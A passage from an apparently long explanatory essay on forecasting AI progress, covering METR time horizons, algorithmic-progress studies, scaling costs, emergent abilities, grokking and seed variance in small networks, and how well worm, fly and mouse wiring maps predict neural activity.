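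Nobody has shown that this explains ARC-AGI-3, and part of the rise may come from the software around the model. Astra scored 63% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure with no upper limit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, describe how METR calculated it in its 2025 study. METR gave 28 models 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

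$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a one-hour horizon then completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds, so a long horizon doesn't guarantee reliability.

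METR found that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so for now it cannot reliably measure whether the trend continues beyond that point.

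The forecast depends heavily on the period one extrapolates from. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours. AI would reach month-long tasks in ten months at 89 days per doubling, but in two years at seven months per doubling. Also, a program can mark most of the tasks measured, and reasoning training has helped most on tasks of this kind.

### What algorithmic progress consists of

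Test scores reflect both better methods and more computation. Some researchers have tried to isolate the contribution of methods, to see whether they improve in many small steps or a few large ones.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the report Kurzweil cited on the rapid progress of software relied on a single example, linear solvers. They searched 57 textbooks and over 1,100 papers and traced the history of 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. About half had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because somebody replaced a method whose number of steps grew exponentially with the size of the problem. For problems with a million items, 30% of the families had improved faster than computer hardware, and for a billion items 43% had.

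The improvements were large and rare. After its first algorithm, the average family had only 1.44 further advances. One family arranges data in a tree so that a computer can look things up as quickly as possible. Finding the best tree by brute force takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method whose running time grows as *n*³, where *n* is the number of items. That same year, Hu and Tucker found one whose running time grows only as *n* log *n*, which makes it about 50 billion times faster than Knuth's for a million items. Fifty years later, nobody had found an exact method that scales better. A trend line would have been useless for forecasting progress in this family before or after 1971.

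Sherry and Thompson counted only methods that guarantee an exact answer, while neural networks give approximate ones. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) reports that approximate methods can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger. Whole programs seem to improve more evenly than single algorithms. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), quote an earlier review by Grace, which found that software for chess, Go, physics simulation and other tasks had improved in small steps, along a fairly smooth curve. A chess program contains many algorithms and adjustments, so the steps in each one partly average out.

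Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate that every nine months better methods halved the computation neural networks needed to classify images with a given accuracy (95% interval: 4 to 25 months). Even this past rate is very uncertain. Over ten years, the central estimate implies that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 10,000, but the ends of the interval imply factors of about a billion and 28.

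For language models, an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation. They also overlapped, so although multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the transformer itself, gives a factor of 21.7, the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

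That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues compared how different designs improve as they get more computation. Before 2017 the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 77-fold at 2017 computation levels to an estimated 352-fold at 2023 levels, even for an early transformer. A better balance between model size and training data, which researchers adopted in 2022, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the transformer supplied 72% of this gain and the rebalancing 16%.

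This contradicts *From AGI to ASI*, which attributes most algorithmic progress to many small changes. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they ran the experiments. But their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so their figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond what they tested. They may not have found the best settings for the LSTM, and they did not test better training data. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, so they may have missed many small improvements.

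If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one breakthrough can produce a smooth trend for years afterwards. They calculate that the efficiency advantage of recent transformers over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as companies use more computation, even if nobody improves the design further. The same models' advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. A steady rise in efficiency is therefore weak evidence that researchers are making steady discoveries.

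### Whether breakthroughs hold up the curve

The main dispute about AI trends is whether they will continue without another breakthrough. Ge and colleagues argue that they won't, and that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as exponential growth does.

First they fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models. Such a curve rises ever faster until its inflection point, then slows and levels off at twice its height there. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. That forecast has already failed. METR's January table lists 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. The curve's height in June was presumably between the two, so its ceiling was about seven hours at most, which Claude Mythos Preview passed within a year.

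Their second model is more interesting. It treats a model's horizon as a product of two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b\,(1 + \gamma_2\, r)$$

where *b* is the ability of the base model, *r* is the contribution of reasoning training, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. Each of *b* and *r* follows its own S-shaped curve. On their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, just as reasoning training began to take over, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. What looks like a single exponential is then one technology taking over from another, and progress levels off unless a third arrives.

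Ge and colleagues offer this as a plausible alternative, not as a forecast. They had few data points, their model has more parameters than METR's straight line, and they evaluated its fit on the same data they used to fit it. The two projections diverge only after about July 2026, and by then the leading models were already at the limit of what METR could measure. Astra's September score on Epoch's index shows no slowdown, but growth continues for a while after an inflection point, so it is too early to tell.

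Their claim about base models looks doubtful. In Epoch's table, the best score for a model without reasoning training rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, a faster rate than before. The leading companies then mostly stopped releasing such models, so nobody can tell from public scores whether base models have since levelled off.

They also prove a theorem about what happens when several S-shaped technologies multiply together. Suppose three technologies each grow as $e^x$ before their inflection points and then level off. At first their product grows as $e^{3x}$. After one levels off, the product grows as $e^{2x}$, then as $e^x$, and finally not at all. With a fixed set of breakthroughs, growth therefore slows in stages, starting long before the plateau. Their fitted model can reproduce the speedup in AI in 2024 because the term in brackets stays near 1 until reasoning training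 starts, so reasoning acts as a newly arrived technology. For growth to stay exponential, new technologies have to arrive about as fast as the old ones level off.

People who trust the trend expect the next advance to come soon because so many laboratories are trying so many ideas, as in Kurzweil's comparison of technology to a gas. In the random-arrival model, if each breakthrough keeps progress going for *L* years, the chance that progress stalls before the next breakthrough arrives is $e^{-rL}$, where *r* is the average number of breakthroughs a year. Alexander's list of landmarks has three in 16 years. At that rate, the chance of a stall is 57% if a breakthrough lasts for three years, but 18% if it lasts for nine.

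The two sides disagree as much about how long breakthroughs last as about how often they come. Ge and colleagues place the inflection point of reasoning training less than two years after its introduction. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the transformer was still becoming more valuable six years after its invention, because companies kept adding computation. If reasoning training also becomes more valuable with added computation, the trend could continue for some time without any new idea; otherwise, it depends on new discoveries, whose timing no one can plan.

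The recent record is too short to decide between them. The faster trend on Epoch's index covers about two years and one breakthrough. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, a five-year forecast from two years of data has an error variance of *K*² × (5 + 12.5), so over two-thirds of the variance comes from not knowing the true drift. If AI's shocks were as large relative to its drift as those of DNA sequencing, one standard error would be about four years of progress, and the next five years might bring anything from one to nine years' worth at the current pace. Epoch's index has been smoother than that so far, but two years is hardly long enough to include many shocks.

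### The cost of scaling

Even a trend that needs no new ideas may become too expensive to continue. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He starts from the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, which relate a language model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) to the computation used in training. If accuracy *a* is defined as one divided by the loss, the computation needed is

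$$C = k\,a^{20}$$

where *k* is a constant. Doubling the accuracy therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling".

Progress has been fast despite this because companies have rapidly increased their spending. Ord cites estimates that the computation used for training grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed to a third each year. Together these give a twelvefold annual increase in effective computation, which doubles accuracy in about five and a half years. But a decade of fourfold annual growth multiplies the computation used by about a million. If chips got no cheaper, a training run that costs, say, $100 million today would then cost $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy.

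Loss is a technical measure of accuracy, and Ord grants that usefulness may rise much faster. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much computation as its predecessor, and each was obviously better. If revenue from better models covers the cost of their successors, companies can keep scaling until they run short of electricity, chips or data. Ord gives no date by which scaling must stop.

Ord also points out that a person learns to think from far less text than a language model needs, which means that much more efficient ways of learning must be possible. If somebody finds one, companies could immediately run it in data centres built for less efficient methods, and AI might improve abruptly. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the size of such a jump would depend on timing. By their figures, every tenfold increase in computation roughly doubled the transformer's advantage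 over the LSTM. If a new design had a similar edge over the transformer, the gain would be about ten times larger if it arrived after computation had grown a thousandfold than if it arrived before. Such a design might also be hard to recognise beforehand, because in small experiments it could look only slightly better than the old one, or even worse.

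## Experiments on abrupt change in trained neural networks

Researchers can retrain a neural network many times, changing only its size, its data or its random starting point, and inspect its parameters at any stage. They can therefore see directly whether gradual changes in the inputs produce sudden results, and sometimes find out why. Nobody can similarly rerun the history of physics to see whether a discovery would come at the same time again.

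### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities, where models did no better than chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. On one simple arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. The technique of asking models for a chain of thought emerged in the same way, helping only at around 100 billion parameters.

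In one case, a larger model overcame a failure that experts had blamed on the method, which bears directly on the claim that AI needs new ideas. The Word in Context test requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected its design was the cause and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, later did clearly better than chance without that change.

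Wei and colleagues noticed that some of the jumps might come from the marking. On six of the tasks, small models were already assigning higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a theory and tested it. If a model gets each step of an answer right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that all *L* steps are right is

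$$p^L$$

Suppose an answer has 50 steps and counts only when every step is right:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 50 steps are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |

The middle and right-hand columns describe the same three models, but the middle one looks like an ability that suddenly appears and the right-hand one looks like steady improvement.

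Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. It also disappeared when they still marked whole answers right or wrong but set many more problems, because a short test can easily miss a low success rate. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

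Multiple-choice marking also has a threshold. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and no credit otherwise, so with two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% takes its score from zero to full marks. Wei and colleagues had cited multiple-choice tests as evidence that strict marking was at best part of the explanation for sudden jumps, because these tests don't require a model to get a series of steps right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that people had labelled emergent appeared under either multiple-choice marking or exact matching. When Schaeffer and colleagues marked LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the probability it gave each option, its jumps disappeared as well.

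A good reply to this critique is that the all-or-nothing measure may be the one that matters in use. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one invalid step proves nothing. In the example above, improving from 95% to 99% per step turns a model that finishes one job in 13 into one that finishes three in five, and its users would reasonably call that sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure depends on what people want, and they don't claim that real emergence is impossible. But they do show that a forecaster who tracks accuracy per step could have predicted many of these jumps.

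### Grokking

Some jumps happen during the training of a single network. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 like hours on a clock. They trained a network on half of all possible division problems, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol, and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps, the network correctly answered nearly all the problems it had seen. It made almost no progress on the unseen problems for about 100,000 steps, then improved until it got nearly all of them right at close to a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late, abrupt generalisation grokking.

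For most of the first 100,000 steps, the network appeared from its scores to have memorised its examples and stopped learning. Networks trained on some other formulas never generalised within the training time allowed, even when they had seen 95% of the table. An observer therefore could not tell from a long flat stretch in the score whether a jump was coming.

The delay also depends on the amount of data. In a related task, when the network saw only 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% raised the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, five such cuts would make the wait five to eight times as long. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules. They traced it to the overall size of the network's parameters and removed it from arithmetic tasks, so learning arithmetic does not require the long delay.

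### What happens before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one of these networks, a one-layer transformer, to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then analysed its parameters and found that it had learned to convert addition into rotation.

It represents each number *a* as a point on a circle, at *ka*/113 of a full turn, where *k* is a whole number. To add two numbers, it adds their rotations, and the wrapping around takes care of itself. With *k* = 1, for instance, 100 and 50 give a rotation of 150/113 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 37/113, and 37 is the right answer. The network then scores every candidate answer *c* by

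$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which equals 1 only when *c* is correct.

One circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 for *k* = 14 but −0.99 for *k* = 35. If all five values count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

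Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing components from the network's output. Removing any of the five waves made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70%, so the other components were only adding noise.

They could then measure how far the rotation method had developed at each stage of training. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when it can use only the five waves. *Excluded loss* is its error on the training problems when it can't use them. Removing the waves does little harm if the network has only memorised its examples, but the error rises if it has come to depend on rotation.

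The network memorised the data during the first 1,400 passes through it. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, both hidden measures showed the rotation method growing, while the ordinary scores stayed flat. The error on unseen problems fell suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the method was already in place and the network was losing its memorised answers. The cause was weight decay, a common part of training that keeps pushing parameters towards zero. Memorising takes larger parameters than rotation does, so weight decay favours rotation once it works. As in the threshold model of technology, steady improvement went unseen until it could affect the result.

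But Nanda and colleagues learned which five waves to track from the finished network, and they acknowledged that their measures could not predict when the jump would come. Later researchers also found that a network can solve the problem in more than one way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings led to different mechanisms. A measure designed for one network may therefore miss the progress of another.

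### The part played by chance

Most studies of emergent abilities trained one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 copies of a small transformer at each size, varying only the random seed, a number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The copies learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that couldn't, with few in between.

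As the networks got larger, the share of successful copies rose gradually. Suppose it rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four sizes. If a laboratory trains one model at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes. The laboratory will then report a jump between the second and third sizes, although the only special thing about that point is that success becomes more likely than failure.

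When Zhao and colleagues replaced strict marking with a continuous measure of error, the copies still fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had not. Only the probability of learning it changed smoothly. This complicates the claim that emergent abilities are a product of how answers are marked. There was also a minimum size for learning the skill. No network with a single layer could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was, but some networks with three layers could.

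Zhao and colleagues then tried a version of the experiment that needed less compute, using a real language model. They made 80 copies of the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, randomly reset part of the final layers in each, and retrained them on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of copies scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The main difference was that the second group had learned to answer in the required format, so an apparent jump in knowledge can come from learning something much more trivial.

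If only 3% of small models acquire a skill, a developer needs to train 99 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Training that many is feasible for very small models but not for the largest, whose developers see only one result and can't measure how results vary across training runs.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of such splits. The study used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all those with 160 million parameters or more did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer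 stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies 1,000 steps apart, in a run of 143,000 steps.

The leap coincided with a change in attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words it uses at each point. To continue a repeated sequence, a model needs one component that looks at the previous word and another that finds the word that came next last time and copies it. Neither is enough alone, so a model with only one is like an invention with a missing part. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components from just after the leap into the model from just before it, the earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect.

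### Forecasting a jump

If the parts of a skill form in a known order, seeing the first part form should help predict when the rest will. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on small transformers learning to continue repeated sequences in an artificial language. Howe trained 30 transformers with identical settings but different random seeds, and they acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, the component that attends to the previous word formed first. Howe used half the runs to set a rule that the skill would appear 975 steps, give or take 150, after this component passed a fixed threshold. The rule was right for all 15 of the other runs.

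He then fixed the rule before testing it on new networks. It was right for ten out of ten with a wider design and nine out of ten with a different artificial language. The jumps in the original 30 runs fell within a fairly narrow range, so a constant guess of step 6,525 would have been off by at most 875 steps, but the rule's margin of error was almost six times smaller. Overall loss also ranked the runs correctly, but only about 50 steps before the jump, when it had practically begun.

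The rule failed in two ways. In a language where looking at the previous word is useful for another reason, it gave a false alarm for all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning the skill. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign in the network's behaviour. The second failure was that the 975-step gap more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Across 80 runs, the warning came at about the same fraction of the way to the skill, roughly 84%, so a warning at step 5,000 means the skill should appear at around step 5,950. This version of the rule was right in all five new runs.

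Howe had less success when he looked for warnings without knowing how the skill works. One general-purpose signal seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but a stricter test showed that it had mostly been detecting his changes to the training procedure. Another forecast, based on the overall size of the parameters, worked well at first but gave no warning once he altered the training so that size no longer tracked progress.

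His results come from a single-author preprint on very small networks and a skill whose precursor other researchers had already identified. They show that some jumps are predictable, which many people had doubted. Nobody has yet shown this for an ability that no model has had, where there is no earlier example to learn the precursor from.

A less demanding approach is to train a small model directly on the skill. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Snell and others in which this training made some abilities appear in smaller models than usual. A developer could use these early results to estimate when larger models will acquire the ability without special training.

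### Jumps in skill and new methods

In all these experiments, skill jumped within a fixed method. People had already invented the transformer and its training procedure, chosen the task and supplied examples with right answers. The network that learned to add by rotation found a procedure that nobody had programmed into it, but mathematicians already knew that procedure, and the network found it by reducing its error on a problem with a known solution. Someone trying to invent the transformer's successor has no set of right answers to practise on.

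The experiments are most useful for judging the necessity claim. Critics often infer from a failure of present systems that AI needs a new method, and the Word in Context case shows how that inference can go wrong. But the inference can also be right, since a one-layer transformer fails at some tasks however wide it is. Baherwani and colleagues also found that transformers of the kind they trained could not learn certain moderately complicated attention patterns once the problem grew large enough. The MLP-Mixer, a network with a different design, learned the correct pattern about ten times better on one such artificial task. The researchers could not have determined from the failure alone whether to change the design or just make the network bigger.

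Acquiring many separate skills may not amount to intelligence either. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) compares a capable system to a calculator, which holds efficient procedures for many problems. It argues that a gifted mathematician is more than even a large collection of calculators because mathematicians reason by analogy. On this view, a sudden gain in arithmetic or question answering is like adding another calculator to the collection. The distinction is reasonable but hard to test, because a large enough collection of skills could produce many of the same answers as reasoning by analogy.

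The experiments support the insufficiency claim only by analogy. Two networks with the same design, data and amount of training can end up with different skills, so steady effort does not guarantee a particular result. But failures became rare in larger networks, and in some tasks they disappeared. If research works similarly, a bigger field would make a breakthrough more likely but not certain, as in the random-arrival model. Experimenters can measure how fast the odds improve by training the same network hundreds of times, but there is only one run to observe for the invention of new methods.

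## What brain wiring predicts and what neuroscience has given machine learning

Two of Allen and Greaves's three routes to human-level AI rely on neuroscience: copying a brain, and designing a machine that borrows its methods. Copying a brain depends on how well researchers can predict its activity from its wiring, which nobody could test in 2011. Since then, researchers have measured signals throughout a worm's head and simulated a whole fly brain, so there are now some tests of such predictions.

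### The worm

*C. elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* dates the field of connectomics to the mapping of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986. The map still had a major gap, in the nerve cord along the belly, when *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* examined it in 2011. That paper said that a wiring diagram may not be enough to understand a nervous system but is probably necessary. Two years later, the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked what else researchers would need to know, such as whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron.

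Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the map. They engineered worms whose neurons fire under purple light and glow when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron at a time, and watched the others for 30 seconds. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

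To find out what the wiring would lead one to expect, they simulated the network. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, estimated from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits, and used standard assumptions about how fast neurons react. Pairs with a strong predicted response did tend to respond more strongly. But the sizes of the responses matched badly. A common score for such a match is

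$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the average}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. Randi and colleagues then used a program to find the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements. The only constraint was that it could not add connections absent from the map. The match improved but was still poor.

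Wiring predicts signals poorly partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the tissue and act on other neurons without a synapse. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, but when the researchers activated it, three types of neuron with no direct link to it responded strongly. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides in the usual way, those responses shrank or disappeared. The wiring predicted signals better in these mutants than in ordinary worms, though still not well. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides.

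They acknowledge that wrong assumptions in the simulation could explain some of the mismatch. The engineered worms also moved at no more than a fifth of the normal speed, so their nervous systems may not have been typical. Drifting chemicals may matter less in a large brain, where they have further to go. But many pairs of neurons that are directly connected on the map showed no signal, and that finding doesn't depend on any simulation. Biologists had the worm's wiring for 37 years before this experiment but couldn't determine from it how strongly one neuron affects another.

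### The fruit fly

The results for fruit flies are more encouraging. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined a wiring map with an assumption about what the circuit is for. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The map showed which neurons connect and through how many synapses, and gene activity indicated whether each connection excites or inhibits. Nobody had measured how quickly each neuron reacts, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type are alike, which reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers. They treated the circuit as a neural network and trained it to detect motion in film clips, adjusting only those numbers.

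The researchers trained the networks without recordings from flies, so they could test the predictions against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond when light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. Taken together, 50 trained networks correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which it is known from experiments. They also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the cells that respond to movement in particular directions.

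Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the information and found that the wiring and the task each contributed something the other didn't. Networks with the true wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns still predicted brightness preferences well, but predicted direction preferences poorly. Networks that were trained but had only a coarse map, which showed how cell types connect and left out individual neurons, predicted activity poorly.

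The 50 networks also disagreed with one another. The real T4c cell responds to upward movement, as did the simulated cell in one group of networks. In a second group it responded to downward movement, and in a third it had no preference. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the networks with the direction reversed were less than half a percent worse than those that had it right. A laboratory that trained a single network could easily have got the wrong answer. But one recording from T4c would rule out the wrong groups, and the remaining networks also had the right brightness preferences for two of the cells that feed into it.

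The method works only if researchers know what the circuit does. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, but nobody could write down a training task for most of the human cortex.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, managed without any training. They simulated 127,400 neurons, all as copies of the same simple unit. If *v* is a neuron's voltage above its resting level and *g* is its input, then

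$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - v}{20\text{ ms}}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{5\text{ ms}}$$

Each time a neuron fires, it raises *g* in the next neuron by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, or lowers it if the connection is inhibitory. A neuron fires and resets when *v* reaches 7 millivolts. By these equations, one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron needs input through roughly 160 synapses at once to fire. The 0.275 was the model's only free parameter, and the other values came from earlier research.

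To simulate the taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire and checked whether the signal reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. It did so in every run with the true wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the simulation and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend. In living flies, ten of those 11 did, as did four of the other 95.

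That makes 95% of the predictions correct, but always answering "no" would have scored 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. The model's more impressive result is that it found ten of those 14 with one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of all 164 predictions they could test were right, or 84% excluding this screen. The model also made a new prediction, that a group of taste neurons which researchers had linked to an attraction to salt would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and real flies behaved that way.

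The model's failures mostly follow from its assumptions. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so an inhibitory neuron acting alone has nothing to suppress. The model therefore missed two inhibitory cell types that affect feeding. It also missed another cell type that seems to work through a neuropeptide, the kind of signal that caused prediction errors in the worm.

The worm and fly studies tested different things, so the 91% doesn't show that a fly's wiring is far more informative than a worm's. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response between almost any two neurons in the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about feeding and grooming, two fly reflexes whose pathways biologists already knew well. A crude model can identify which neurons matter to a reflex even if it gets nearly every quantity wrong, and Shiu and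 colleagues warn that their predicted firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

Some researchers use the structure of the fly's wiring map to predict how its brain works. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, argued from connections alone that six cell types help the fly see shapes, and left it to experimenters to check. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* concludes from a mathematical analysis of the wiring that activity in the fly brain mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons. If so, experimenters could study one group at a time, and Koch's estimate of 10 million years for the visual cortex would be a poor guide to brains in general. But this is also a prediction, and someone still has to stimulate real neurons to find out whether the groups are as separate as they look.

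### How much one wiring diagram leaves open

A simple example shows why the fly networks could differ. A signal of size 1 passes through two neurons. The first multiplies it by *a* and the second by *b*, and the circuit must output 6. The wiring and the task require only that *ab* = 6, so the values could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair with that product. If someone records a signal of 2 from the first neuron, then *a* is 2 and *b* must be 3.

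Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of this problem. One artificial network, the "teacher", stood in for the brain. A second network, the "student", had the same connections but was not given the properties of the individual neurons, such as how strongly each reacts to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and tested how well it predicted the rest. Two of their teachers used real wiring, one from the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the other from the circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

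The longer paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that a connectome plus a task is often not enough to determine the activity, just as in the example. But recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity. The number needed depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on the size of the network. If a thousand neurons all follow mixtures of the same five patterns, a handful of well-chosen recordings may be enough, and the same would be true of a million neurons. Without the wiring, the student failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

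This is good news for brain emulation, because scientists can take their time mapping dead tissue but can record from only a small share of a large brain. How much it helps depends on the number of patterns in a mammal's brain, which could be very large. The theory also assumes that the student is the right kind of model. If the brain also sends signals through drifting chemicals and the student has only synapses, more recordings won't add the chemical signaling to the model.

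### Mice and larger brains

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the best overview of how far brain mapping and simulation have come. In it, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. They count a model as covering the "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

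The cost of mapping a brain's wiring has halved roughly every five years since 1986, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm connectome to about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording has improved faster. The amount of data that researchers can collect from living neurons at one moment has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Allen and Greaves doubted that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, and for these raw measurements they seem to have been wrong.

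The largest dense map of a mouse's brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS consortium published it in 2025, after recording the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, most of which nobody has checked by hand. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so mapping them all would cost $7 billion even at $100 each, and mouse neurons are harder to trace than those of a fish larva. Images of the whole brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

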